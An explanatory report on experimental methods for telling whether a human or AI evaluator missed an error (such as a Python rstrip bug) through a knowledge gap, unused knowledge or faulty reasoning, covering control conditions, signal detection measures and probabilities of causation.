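# Supplying the missing fact to test whether an evaluator's failure was a knowledge gap

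## The test and the question it answers

An *evaluator*, the person or AI model that judges whether work is correct, will sometimes approve work that is wrong. One way to find out why is to give the evaluator a fact that bears on the error and see whether the evaluator then reports the error. Versions of this test are used in psychology, medicine, software engineering and AI research. It is easy to read too much into the result, because an evaluator who never knew the fact and one who knew it but did not think of it can react to it in the same way.

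Take a small piece of code. A program has to turn the names of text files into titles, so that "invoice.txt" becomes "invoice". Its author, who may be a person or an AI coding assistant, writes this in the programming language Python:

```python
def title(filename):
    return filename.rstrip(".txt")
```

A reviewer reads `rstrip(".txt")` as "remove .txt from the right-hand end", tries it on "invoice.txt", gets "invoice" and approves it. The same call turns "report.txt" into "repor". Python's `rstrip` treats its argument as a set of characters, here the full stop, t and x, and deletes characters from the right until it reaches one outside the set. It leaves "invoice" intact only because e is not in the set, and it deletes the last t of "report" along with the extension.

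According to the Python documentation, the argument is "not a suffix; rather, all combinations of its values are stripped", and a separate method, `removesuffix`, does what the author wanted. The experimenter shows the reviewer this entry. The reviewer rereads the code and reports the error.

Programmers make this mistake often. In *PEP 616*, the proposal that added `removesuffix` to Python, Sweeney (2020) cited repeated confusion among users as a reason for the change. In *Tripped up by Rstrip*, Guest (2021) showed that simple tests can miss the mistake. A function that strips ".jpg" in the same way passes tests on "cat.jpg", "selfie.jpg" and "emoji.gif", but turns "dog.jpg" into "do". A reviewer who tries a few plausible names may see nothing wrong, so the experimenter can infer little about what the reviewer knows from the approval alone.

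Some reviewers miss a bug involving `rstrip` because they don't know how the method works, and others know but don't think of it. On a Python discussion forum, the programmer Przemysław Chojnacki asked why "test.txt" had come out as "tes". Another member answered with one line of code, in which `rstrip("t.x")`, with the characters shuffled, still reduced "abc.txt" to "abc". That was enough for Chojnacki, who replied that he had always pointed others to the documentation and that "this time it was me that forgot this". Another poster, puzzled by similar behaviour with ".py", admitted missing the entry in the documentation. Neither was reviewing someone else's code, and Chojnacki's remark is ambiguous because he may have forgotten how the method works or forgotten to look it up. People's own accounts of why they missed something often leave the cause unclear, which is one reason to want an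 experiment.

The question also arises for prose. Suppose an evaluator approves a long answer about Marie Curie that says both of her Nobel Prizes were in physics. Her 1903 prize was in physics, but her 1911 prize was in chemistry, as the Nobel Prize organisation records on its page *Marie Curie*. The evaluator finds the error when told that the 1911 prize was in chemistry. Here the supplied fact directly contradicts a sentence in the answer, whereas the reviewer of the code still has to apply the documentation to a file name. The fact also shows the evaluator which of the answer's dozens of claims to doubt, and that hint alone can be enough for it to catch the error.

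### Three causes of a missed error

A *missed error* is a real error in the work that the evaluator did not report. It can have at least three causes.

In a *knowledge gap*, the evaluator lacked a fact needed to recognise the error. For example, the reviewer might never have learned that `rstrip` takes a set of characters, or the reader of the Curie answer might not know what the 1911 prize was for. Rereading the work won't reliably supply the missing fact, although a reviewer who happened to test the code on "report.txt" would see the fault without it.

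*Unused knowledge* means that the evaluator knew the fact but did not use it. The psychologist Lisa Fazio (2020), in *Fact or Fake?*, calls this "knowledge neglect". For example, many people answer the question of how many animals Moses took on the ark without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Fazio explains that people expect most of what they read to be true, so they settle for "good enough" instead of searching everything they know for a contradiction. A code reviewer who can explain `rstrip` correctly may pass the faulty line for the same reason.

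*Limited reasoning* is a different failure, in which the evaluator has all the necessary facts in mind but does not complete the inference. For example, a reviewer might remember, while reading the line, that `rstrip` takes a set of characters. The reviewer correctly concludes that a set containing the characters of ".txt" will remove the extension, but does not ask what happens to a name that ends in t before the extension. Similarly, if the Curie answer correctly dated her prizes to 1903 and 1911 but put them nine years apart, the evaluator could catch the error by subtraction, without any further fact about Curie.

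These definitions depend on stating the needed fact precisely. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, describe a physician who has heard of myelodysplastic syndrome, a disorder of the bone marrow, but does not know that it can present in a particular way. The physician lacks the one piece of knowledge that would have brought the disease to mind, but to an outside observer may seem to have known the disease and failed to think of it. Similarly, a reviewer can know that `rstrip` "removes things from the right" and still have a knowledge gap about the method.

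A model's failure to produce a fact on request also does not prove that it lacks the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but could not recall. To test storage, they gave the model the source text up to the point where the fact appeared and asked it either to complete the statement or to answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses on either task were correct. To test recall, they asked about the fact without that text, in two phrasings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play).

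The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed the recall test on roughly a quarter to a third of them. So an AI evaluator that overlooks an error on a well-documented subject may well have the relevant fact in its weights. This inference is indirect, because Calderon and colleagues tested question answering, not the judging of work. It also does not extend to a company's private documentation, which a model may never have seen.

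### What the experimenter can supply, and when

The simplest thing to supply is a statement, such as "`rstrip` removes any trailing characters in the given set" or "Curie's 1911 prize was in chemistry". The evaluator then has little to do except apply it. Documentation is closer to what a reviewer would have at work, but the evaluator has to find the relevant sentence in it. The wording of the documentation also matters. Guest traced the entry for `rstrip` back to Python 2.3, where it described the removal of characters but included no warning that the argument is not a suffix. The later entry adds that warning to the same fact, so it helps the reviewer in two ways.

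A reference answer, meaning a correct answer to the same question, can expose an error without filling the knowledge gap behind it. A reviewer who is shown a version of the function that uses `removesuffix` can spot the discrepancy, try both versions on a few names and reject the faulty one without learning the rule behind `rstrip`. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied AI models as judges of other models' answers. In *No Free Labels*, they compared a judge without a reference answer to a student who grades an exam without the answer key. The reference answer itself has to be correct. When they checked 40 AI-written reference answers for mathematics and reasoning questions in a widely used benchmark, they found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent.

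Finally, the experimenter can give the evaluator a search tool. This also tests whether the evaluator doubts a claim enough to check it, since someone who feels sure that both of Curie's prizes were in physics has no reason to search. If the evaluator still doesn't report the error, the fact may have been too hard to find, or the evaluator may never have looked. Supplying the search results directly removes that uncertainty, but the experimenter then chooses which claims to check.

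An experimenter who supplies the fact before the first judgement has to compare two groups, one with the fact and one without. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used this design. Separate groups of people rated the accuracy of sentences written by an AI model, and some groups saw search results and quotations from web pages while they did so. The design gives an average effect, but it cannot identify which individual misses would have been corrected by the evidence.

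The experimenter can instead wait until an evaluator misses an error, then supply the missing fact. This seems a more direct way to explain a particular failure, because the result concerns one evaluator and one error. But the evaluator is also reviewing the work a second time, and may guess from the request alone that something is wrong with it. The experimenter needs control conditions to separate these influences from the effect of the fact.

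### Hits and false alarms

To measure the effect of a supplied fact, an experimenter needs many pieces of work, some faulty and some correct, because a single *recovery* (an error missed without the fact and caught with it) is only anecdotal evidence. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty work that the evaluator reports as wrong, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct work that it reports as wrong.

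Suppose a reviewer sees 50 faulty functions and 50 correct ones. Without documentation, the reviewer flags 20 of the faulty functions and 5 of the correct ones, a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%. With documentation, the reviewer flags 35 of the faulty ones, so the hit rate rises to 70%. If the false alarms stay at 5, the reviewer has become better at telling faulty code from correct code. If they rise to 20, much of the gain may come from flagging code more readily, which the hit rate alone would not show.

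Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish randomised trial in which radiologists read mammograms either with AI support or by standard double reading. The hit rate for cancers was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. In both arms the radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, a false alarm rate of 1.5%. The AI system supplied more than facts, so the trial does not show what caused the misses, but hits rose without a rise in false alarms, as one would hope with a useful aid. Medical writers call the hit rate "sensitivity", but from here on this report uses the word as it is used in the study of judgement, for the ability to tell wrong work from right work, as distinct from a readiness to report errors.

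### Why the cause matters for oversight

People and AI models now check a great deal of AI output, and the checking is getting harder. Jain and colleagues say that human raters find it harder to verify factual claims as AI systems take on more difficult tasks. Volume is also a problem in software, where AI can write code faster than people can review it, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The paper drew on 24 interviews and a survey with 2,590 responses at a large software company. Developers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty in keeping up. One of the strategies they found most useful was directing reviewers' attention to the most important concerns.

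A remedy aimed at the wrong cause wastes reviewers' scarce attention. If reviewers approve the `rstrip` line because of a knowledge gap, they need documentation, a search tool or a colleague who knows the language well. If they know the rule but don't think of it, more documentation only gives them more to read. A prompt at the right moment, or a checklist item about calls that strip characters, should help more. Fazio reports that people get much better at identifying false news headlines when someone asks them to slow down and consider whether the headline is accurate. If the cause is limited reasoning, reviewers need more time or a smaller task. For example, they could trace a single file name through the function letter by letter before judging the whole function.

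Medical researchers have argued for years over whether diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Mamede and colleagues cite a review of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals that attributed only about 3% to missing knowledge and most of the rest to faulty reasoning. If that were right, the obvious response would be to train doctors to reason more carefully. Critics reply that a reviewer working backwards from an error can often see what went wrong in the reasoning but not why, and that such studies may underestimate missing knowledge.

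Mamede and colleagues addressed the dispute with an experiment on 62 hospital residents in Rotterdam. The residents first saw cases of certain diseases and later diagnosed new cases, four of which looked like those diseases but were something else. They then took a test on which findings go with which disease. Residents who scored in the upper half were misled by the resemblance in an average of 0.35 of the four cases, compared with 0.97 for those in the lower half. Both groups spent about 80 seconds on each of these cases. The researchers concluded that doctors may need to reflect further to resist a misleading resemblance, but that reflection succeeds only when they have the relevant knowledge.

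The experiment supports matching the remedy to the cause, but the researchers measured knowledge and did not supply it, so some other difference between the groups could have produced the result. They also gave the residents at most two seconds to judge each finding, so the test probably recorded some knowledge gaps where a resident knew the fact but was slow to recall it. Sánchez reviewed the wider literature and concludes that biases and missing knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure to a similar degree, and that training against bias alone has had inconsistent benefits. This would imply that decision aids should help most when they improve access to knowledge, but Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly.

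For AI evaluators, extra reasoning time may remedy unused knowledge as well as limited reasoning. When Calderon and colleagues let models reason before answering, those built for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. Each question concerned a single fact and required no chain of inference, so the extra time apparently helped the models recall what they already knew. An AI reviewer that catches the `rstrip` error after longer deliberation may therefore have completed an inference or simply remembered how `rstrip` works.

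## What recovered detection does and does not prove

Recovery doesn't prove that the evaluator lacked the fact. The reviewer approved the `rstrip` line, then reported the error after reading the documentation, which suggests that the reviewer hadn't known how `rstrip` works. Doctors call this reasoning *ex juvantibus* (Latin for "from that which helps") when they infer the cause of an illness from the treatment that relieved it. It can go badly wrong. For example, aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them.

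Inferring a cause from the remedy that works can be sound. If antacids relieve a patient's chest pain and nitrates, the standard drug for angina, do not, then heartburn becomes the more likely cause, because antacids should do little for angina. Supplying a fact would be just as informative if it helped only evaluators who lacked the fact and if nothing else changed when the experimenter supplied it. Usually neither condition holds. A recovery therefore proves only that the whole intervention was sufficient for this evaluator to catch this error. That intervention includes the content of the fact, its wording, its timing and the evaluator's awareness that somebody chose to supply it.

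### Facts that help people who already know them

Documentation also helps a reviewer who knows that `rstrip` takes a set of characters but isn't thinking of it. It can also help a reviewer who has the rule in mind but hasn't finished working out what it implies, because the warning in the current Python entry states part of what the reviewer would otherwise have to infer.

*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in language models that answer questions. It used 287 multiple-choice questions in Korean, built from existing tests, including professional licensing exams. Eight models answered each question with no help, with three relevant facts, and with those facts plus statements about how they relate, such as which rule is the principle and which the exception. Another model sorted wrong answers by cause. When three Korean models worked without help, 67–79% of their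 wrong answers came from misapplying the right knowledge. Yet on questions where only one rule applied, the facts alone resolved most errors, and seven of the eight models then answered at least 83% correctly. The facts must therefore have corrected some answers in which the model already had the right rule.

If supplying a fact helps evaluators who already knew it almost as much as those who didn't, a recovery is very weak evidence of a knowledge gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that supplying the fact corrects 90% of misses by evaluators who lacked it and 75% of misses by evaluators who already knew it. An experimenter who initially puts the probability of a knowledge gap at 50% should raise it to only about 55% after a recovery. Interpreting a high recovery rate among evaluators who lacked the fact therefore requires knowing the rate among those who had it.

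Three relevant facts probably help a model that already knows them because it no longer has to work out which of the many rules it knows about, say, taxation apply to the case. The facts alone were less often enough when two or more rules competed. Models given only the facts answered 63–94% of these questions correctly, and adding statements about how the rules relate raised every model's accuracy by another 3–15 percentage points. An experimenter who supplied those statements and attributed every recovery to missing knowledge would be overlooking that the statements also contain inferences the model would otherwise have had to make.

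### What else arrives with the fact

If the experimenter supplies the fact after the miss, the evaluator also gets a second look at the same work. A reviewer who hurried the first time may catch the `rstrip` error on rereading, regardless of what the experimenter supplied.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) studied an AI judge that marks short factual answers as right or wrong, and tried to separate the effect of a second look from the effect of new evidence. They measured coverage, the share of answers on which they could accept the judge's verdict while keeping the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. On questions that require several facts, with a limit of 20%, coverage was 5% when the judge relied on memory, 7% when it was asked to check its own verdict, and 74% when it was given web search results. The second look therefore seems to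 have contributed almost nothing, and Badshah and colleagues credit the retrieved evidence.

However, they also ran the judge with the search prompt but left the space for results empty, and their table reports 57% coverage for this condition. That conflicts with their text, which reports 7% or less for every control without retrieval. If the table is right, about three quarters of the gain came from the prompt around the evidence. On an easier set of questions, coverage was 59% from memory, 83% with the empty prompt and 100% with search results. The comparison covers one small model judging its own answers, and coverage depends on the judge's confidence as well as its accuracy, so the proportions may not carry over to other evaluators. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a supplied fact caused all of the improvement that followed.

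A supplied fact can also *leak* information about the error beyond the fact's own content. It can show the evaluator where to look, as the note about Curie's 1911 prize did. Similarly, a reviewer given the entry for `rstrip` can go straight to the only line in a 300-line file that calls it.

A leak of kind tells the evaluator what sort of error to look for. If the file calls `rstrip` in ten places, the documentation for `rstrip` doesn't identify the faulty call, but the reviewer can stop looking for missing permission checks and loops that run once too often. Like a leak of location, this helps even a reviewer who has known the rule for years. If telling the reviewer to "look at line 40 again" would have produced the same recovery, the reviewer didn't need to be told the rule.

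### "Why else would they tell me?"

A leak of existence reveals to the evaluator that there is an error. It is the hardest leak to avoid because it comes from supplying a fact. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) described conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect one another to be relevant. A reviewer who approves a function and then receives a page about `rstrip` will wonder why, and the most sensible answer is that something is wrong with the call to `rstrip`.

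*Judgement in a Social Context* (Schwarz, 1993) argues that people bring this expectation into experiments. They assume that whatever the experimenter tells them bears on the task, because communicated information "comes with a guarantee of relevance", a phrase Schwarz takes from Sperber and Wilson. Experimenters often deliberately give participants irrelevant information, and the participants have no reason to suspect it.

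Schwarz and three colleagues tested this with a description of a man who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants estimated the probability that he was an engineer, knowing that only 30% of the group he came from were engineers. Those who believed a psychologist had written the description estimated 76% on average. Others read the same description but believed a computer had put it together from randomly drawn sentences, and their average was 40%. The 36-point difference therefore came from what participants believed about why they were reading the description.

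Wright and Wells, whose work Schwarz also reviews, found the same effect with essays. Participants inferred that an essay's author agreed with its position even though the author had been told which side to argue. They presumably assumed the essay was informative ("otherwise, why were they given the essay?"). They made the inference less often when Wright and Wells told them that the materials had been picked at random and that some might be irrelevant.

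Schwarz's review describes two other findings that matter for designing a knowledge test. Krosnick, Li and Lehman found that people gave more weight to the information they received last, an effect that largely disappeared when they learned the order was random. A reviewer who receives the fact after approving the code may therefore give it extra weight. Dodd and Bradshaw found that leading questions about a car accident distorted people's reports when the researcher asked them, but not when the questions were attributed to the defendant's lawyer. So the size of a leak probably depends on who supplies the fact and what the evaluator thinks that person wants. Supplying the fact before the first judgement avoids prompting a second look, but the evaluator can still consider why it was included.

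### Greater readiness to report errors

An evaluator who suspects an error may report one whether or not the work contains one, so false alarms can rise along with hits.

Signal detection theory separates this readiness to report from sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain it with two overlapping distributions. Applied to code review, each function arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and faulty functions arouse more on average. The reviewer reports an error when the suspicion passes a threshold. A supplied fact can move the two distributions apart, which increases sensitivity, or it can lower the threshold, which only makes the reviewer readier to report. The usual measure of sensitivity is

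d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of zero means the evaluator can't tell faulty work from correct work. The table compares two ways a supplied fact might raise the hit rate from 30% to 50%.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
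| Without the fact | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| With the fact, more false alarms | 50% | 23% | 0.74 |
| With the fact, no more false alarms | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |

If false alarms rise to 23%, the 20-point gain in hits reflects no gain in sensitivity. Subtracting false alarms from hits would hide this, because the difference grows from 20 points to 27 while d′ stays about the same. Stanislaw and Todorov list this "corrected" hit rate among the measures that mix sensitivity with readiness to report. In the earlier example of 50 faulty and 50 correct functions, hits rose from 40% to 70%. If false alarms also rose from 10% to 40%, d′ would fall from 1.03 to 0.78. The reviewer would catch many more errors but be worse at telling faulty functions from correct ones.

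The formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve for both faulty and sound work and varies equally in both. An experimenter can test this assumption with confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts. Ratings also allow a measure of sensitivity that does not require equal variation. A more basic problem is that an experimenter who supplies facts only after misses cannot calculate a false alarm rate, because every piece of work in the follow-up is faulty.

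Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which instructing jurors on the meaning of reasonable doubt changed their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Bad News, an online game that teaches players the tricks of misinformation, seems to have had a similar effect. Early studies reported that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. But *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of the available experiments, which found that in all but two the game made players more sceptical of both true and false headlines without improving their ability to tell them apart.

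One of the two exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India, who rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in either discrimination or scepticism. The original improvement may have come from easier headlines in the second test. The choice of items can also make a general rise in scepticism look like a benefit. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* points out that this can happen if people start out believing the false items and doubting the true ones.

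AI code reviewers also vary in their readiness to report errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often rejected correct code when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, although the request added no information about the code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a study by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but their false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. At a hit rate of 96.5%, d′ would be about 3.9 with a 2% false alarm rate and 1.6 with a 59% rate.

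### How many misses would the fact have prevented?

Suppose that the fact improves detection without raising false alarms. In a randomised experiment, 30% of reviewers catch an error without the fact and 58% catch it with the fact. The fact reduces misses by 40%, not 28%, because the 28-point gain should be divided by the 70% of reviewers who miss the error without the fact.

The relevant quantity is what Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the *probability of sufficiency*. In this setting it is the share of misses that the fact would have turned into catches. Imagine 100 reviewers, of whom 30 would catch the error without the fact and 70 would miss it. With the fact, 58 of the same 100 would catch it. If the fact never hurts, the original 30 are all among those 58, and the other 28 come from the 70 who would have missed it. The share is 28 out of 70, or 40%. If *p*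 is the detection rate without the fact and *q* the rate with it, this is

(q − p) / (1 − p)

If the fact can also make some of the 30 miss the error, the share is less certain. In the extreme case, all 30 miss it when given the fact, so the 58 catches all come from the other 70 reviewers and the share is 58 out of 70, or 83%. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because no reviewer is in both groups, and the detection rates are 30% and 58% either way. Without an assumption about harm, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 83%.

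Supplying a fact can make an evaluator's judgement worse. A reviewer who would have tried a few file names might read that `rstrip` removes trailing characters, feel reassured and skip the test. A reference answer might also be wrong; Krumdick and colleagues found that many of those they checked were. Badshah and colleagues found that search results made their judge less certain on 14–29% of items, mostly on question sets where the results were only partly relevant or disagreed with one another. Good documentation seems very unlikely to mislead every reviewer who would otherwise have succeeded, so the true share is probably much closer to 40% than to 83%. But that is a judgement about the documentation, and the two detection rates don't establish it. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to narrow the range using partial knowledge of the causal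 structure.

A manager may also want to know what share of the reviewers who had the documentation and caught the error needed it to do so. Tian and Pearl call this the *probability of necessity*. It is 28 out of 58, or 48%, if knowing the fact never causes a reviewer to miss the error, and could be as high as 100% otherwise. Both probabilities describe groups, so even if exactly 40% of the misses were preventable, the experiment would not show which 28 of the 70 reviewers would have caught the error had they known the fact.

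Tian and Pearl discuss a similar problem, in which a patient who has survived without a drug wonders whether it is safe to start taking it. They recommend a trial on patients in that position. The equivalent here is to find reviewers who have missed the error and give the fact to a random half of them. This measures recovery among the right people, but it assumes that they have not changed since the miss. A reviewer who has approved a function may want to defend that verdict, or may become suspicious when asked to judge the function again.

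AI evaluators make this easier because an experimenter can repeatedly run fresh copies of the same model on the same code, with and without the fact, and estimate how often the model catches a particular error in each condition. These detection rates don't show why the fact helped, since a model that needed a reminder could produce the same rates as one that had never learned the rule.

### When the fact does not help

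An evaluator who misses the error even after being given the fact may still have had a knowledge gap, because they may not believe the fact or may not understand it. Someone who is sure that both of Curie's prizes were in physics may take an unsourced note about chemistry for a mistake. A beginner could easily read the `rstrip` entry without seeing what it means for "report.txt".

Or the evaluator may lack a second fact. A reviewer who has learned the rule still needs to know what file names the program will receive. If the reviewer wrongly believes that every name has a number right before the extension, the line looks harmless.

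Language models also fail to use facts they have just received. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) gave models facts that conflicted with what they had learned and asked them multi-step reasoning questions. The models often did not follow the supplied facts, and sometimes answered wrongly even when they had correctly included the facts in their reasoning. They failed whether or not they had known the facts beforehand.

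An evaluator with a search tool may still never receive the missing fact. Badshah and colleagues examined cases in which search results failed to correct their judge. Sometimes the results were off topic or lacked the specific fact. Sometimes they contained the evidence but the judge still reached the wrong verdict, for example by rejecting an answer because its wording didn't match exactly. In other cases, the scoring procedure had rejected an answer close in meaning to the reference answer. If an evaluator keeps approving a supposed error, the experimenter should therefore also check whether the answer is actually wrong.

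Still, a failure to recover can be informative. With the invented rates used earlier, supplying the fact fails to correct 10% of misses by reviewers who lacked it and 25% of misses by those who already knew it. An experimenter who started at 50% should therefore lower the probability of a knowledge gap to about 29%. In this case a failed recovery is stronger evidence about the cause than a successful one, but it is far from ruling out missing knowledge.

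### Knowing when a fact matters

Some people would object to separating knowledge gaps from unused knowledge, because knowing when a rule matters is also knowledge. For example, a reviewer might be able to state the rule for `rstrip` but never have learned that programmers often misuse it to remove file extensions. This reviewer lacks a fact that experienced reviewers know and that an experimenter could supply in one sentence, even though the failure may seem like unused knowledge. The physicians whom Mamede and colleagues describe were in a similar position if they had heard of a disease but did not know which findings set it apart.

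Kim and colleagues define knowledge failures differently from this report. They count an answer as a knowledge failure if the model recalls a false fact or "never engages the required rule". This puts a model that could have stated the rule on request in the same class as one that never learned it. The distinction between recalling a rule and applying it is also imprecise. When two people independently rated how much application 60 questions required, their agreement was only 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

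The objection is right that whether a failure counts as a knowledge gap depends on how the experimenter words the needed fact. The reviewer has unused knowledge if the fact is "`rstrip` removes any characters in the set", but may have a knowledge gap if it is "check every `rstrip` call that is meant to remove an extension". But if every lapse of attention counts as ignorance of a rule about when to pay attention, no lapse can count as unused knowledge. The explanation is also no better, because the reviewer could learn the new rule and still fail to think of it on a busy afternoon.

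The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested language models on clinical reasoning tasks and, separately, on the knowledge those tasks required. The models scored about 92% on the knowledge questions and 25% on the tasks. Giving them the same facts again would probably not help, even if one could say that they lacked knowledge of how the facts applied. In the `rstrip` case, an experimenter can find out which remedy a reviewer needs by asking what `rstrip(".txt")` does to "report.txt", preferably after the review, because the question would remind the reviewer of the fact.

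## Control conditions and a worked example

Asking a reviewer what `rstrip(".txt")` does to "report.txt" shows only whether that reviewer knows the rule. To find out how much of a recovery came from being told the rule and how much from a second look or a hint, an experimenter has to give different reviewers different parts of the help and compare how many recover.

Suppose 600 reviewers have each approved a 300-line Python file. The file calls ten library functions, including `rstrip`, and its only error is the `rstrip(".txt")` line. The experimenter randomly divides the reviewers into six groups of 100 and asks everyone, in the same words, to review the file again. The groups differ only in what comes with the request. All the figures in this example are invented.

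| What the group receives with the request | Recoveries out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Documentation for ten functions that the file doesn't call | 12 |
| The faulty line highlighted, without documentation | 30 |
| Documentation for all ten functions that the file calls | 35 |
| Documentation for `rstrip` alone | 55 |
| Documentation for `rstrip`, with the faulty line highlighted | 70 |

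### What each group rules out

The group that received nothing shows the effect of a second look alone. These reviewers had more time, and some were probably unlucky or tired the first time. Being asked to look again may also have made them suspicious. Judging by this group, about ten of the 55 recoveries in the `rstrip` group would have happened without any documentation.

The documentation for ten unrelated functions is a *sham fact*, which is true but irrelevant material of similar length and form. It works like the placebo in a drug trial. Any documentation might make reviewers read more carefully or wonder why someone sent it, and the sham packet has these effects without containing the fact. Here it produced only two more recoveries than a bare second look, and with groups of 100 a difference of up to about nine could easily be chance. A sham can have a larger effect. When Kumar, Pothuneedi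 and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave an AI judge the source text for a different item, the judge found more real errors but also raised many more false alarms.

A sham has to be believable, because reviewers who notice that the file calls none of the ten functions may put the packet aside within seconds. A better sham would keep the entries for the nine other functions in the file and replace only the entry for `rstrip`. That entry includes a warning that the argument is not a suffix, so its replacement should include a warning too.

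Highlighting the line tests whether reviewers only needed to know where to look. Thirty reviewers caught the error with the line highlighted, 20 more than with a second look alone. Some presumably remembered the rule when they read the line closely, and others may have tried a few file names.

The next two groups received the same entry for `rstrip`, word for word, but 35 reviewers recovered when it came with nine other entries and 55 recovered when it came alone. Removing the other entries shows the reviewer which function to suspect and also makes it unnecessary to search for the relevant entry. Either effect could explain the extra 20 recoveries.

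### Four estimates of one effect

An experimenter who ran only the `rstrip` group would conclude that the fact corrected 55% of the misses. Subtracting the ten misses that a second look alone corrected gives 45%, but this still includes any corrections that happened because the choice of a single, relevant entry hinted at the error.

The two ten-entry packets allow a stricter comparison, because neither singles out the faulty call. The difference between them is 35 − 12, or 23 percentage points. This may be too low, because reviewers have to find the fact in the packet before it can help them. Those who believe that `rstrip` removes a suffix have the least reason to read its entry, since they think they already know what it does. If they skip it, they would count as people whom the fact didn't help. Recording which entries each reviewer opens would show how often this happens. The difference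 could also be too high, because the nine other entries might prompt reviewers to go through the file call by call, which the sham packet would not do.

The remaining estimate compares the two groups that saw the highlighted line. Both knew where to look, so the difference of 70 − 30, or 40 points, should reflect what the documentation adds beyond the location. This requires several assumptions. One is that the entry reveals nothing more about where to look than the highlighting does. That is reasonable if the line contains a single call, but if it contained four, the entry would also show which one to doubt. Another is that receiving a document has no effect of its own on someone already looking at the right line. A seventh group, given the highlighted line and a sham entry, would test that.

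With 100 reviewers per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 34 points for the first comparison and from 27 to 53 for the second, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the two effects differ. The 23-point effect is closer to what a company could expect from attaching documentation to every review, where nobody highlights the faulty line. The 40-point effect is more useful for explaining the misses, because it shows how often reviewers who are looking at the right line still need the fact.

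If extra help never makes a reviewer miss the error, the results from the two highlighted groups divide the reviewers into three parts. Thirty per cent could catch the error without the fact once they knew where to look. Another 40% also needed the fact. The remaining 30% needed something more, such as help with the inference or information about the file names the program would receive.

If the documentation misleads no one, 40% is the share of reviewers who would catch the error with it and miss it without it, which Tian and Pearl call the probability of necessity and sufficiency. If it can mislead people, the share could be as high as 70%, although a figure that high is hard to believe if the entry is accurate. Even if the share were exactly 40%, it would not be the share of reviewers with a knowledge gap, because some of them may only have needed a reminder.

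### Choosing the material without knowing the error

Most importantly, whoever puts the packet together should not know where the error is. Someone who knows will tend to pick the one relevant page, cut it to the decisive sentence and place it first, even when trying to be fair. A packet containing only the documentation for `rstrip` is an example.

The simplest safeguard is a mechanical rule, fixed before anyone reviews the work. For example, a program could attach the complete official entry for every library function the file calls, in the order the calls appear. For the answer about Marie Curie, the rule could supply one source passage for every claim, including the dozens that are correct. The passage about the 1911 prize would then not stand out any more than the one about her birthplace.

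Such packets get long when a file calls 80 functions. Length seems to be a modest problem for AI judges, since Kumar and colleagues found that hiding the right source among up to ten irrelevant ones lowered their judge's hit rate by only 2–5 points. The drop would probably be larger for a busy human reviewer.

A mechanical rule can also leave out the needed fact. For example, Python documentation won't reveal an error that depends on what customers call their files. After the experimenter has finalized the packets, a second person who knows the errors should check which packets contain the needed facts, without changing any of the packets. If a reviewer still misses the error with a packet that lacks the fact, that reviewer has not been tested for a knowledge gap.

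All 600 reviewers in the example have a faulty file, so a reviewer who objects to anything that arrives with documentation would get a perfect score. The experimenter should therefore run the same six conditions on another set of reviewers, who have approved a correct file, and highlight a correct line where the others see the faulty one.

The correct file should keep `rstrip` and use it properly. Replacing it with `removesuffix` would fix the error, but it would also change the list of functions and therefore the packet. For example, `comment.rstrip("!")` correctly turns "wow!!!" into "wow" if the aim is to delete every exclamation mark at the end. As Sweeney explained in the proposal for the new method, `removesuffix` deletes at most one copy of the suffix, so it would leave "wow!!". A reviewer who has read the warning about `rstrip` and demands `removesuffix` everywhere would reject this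 correct line. If many reviewers do, some of the 55 recoveries reflect a greater readiness to report errors, and d′ will measure how much sensitivity the documentation added.

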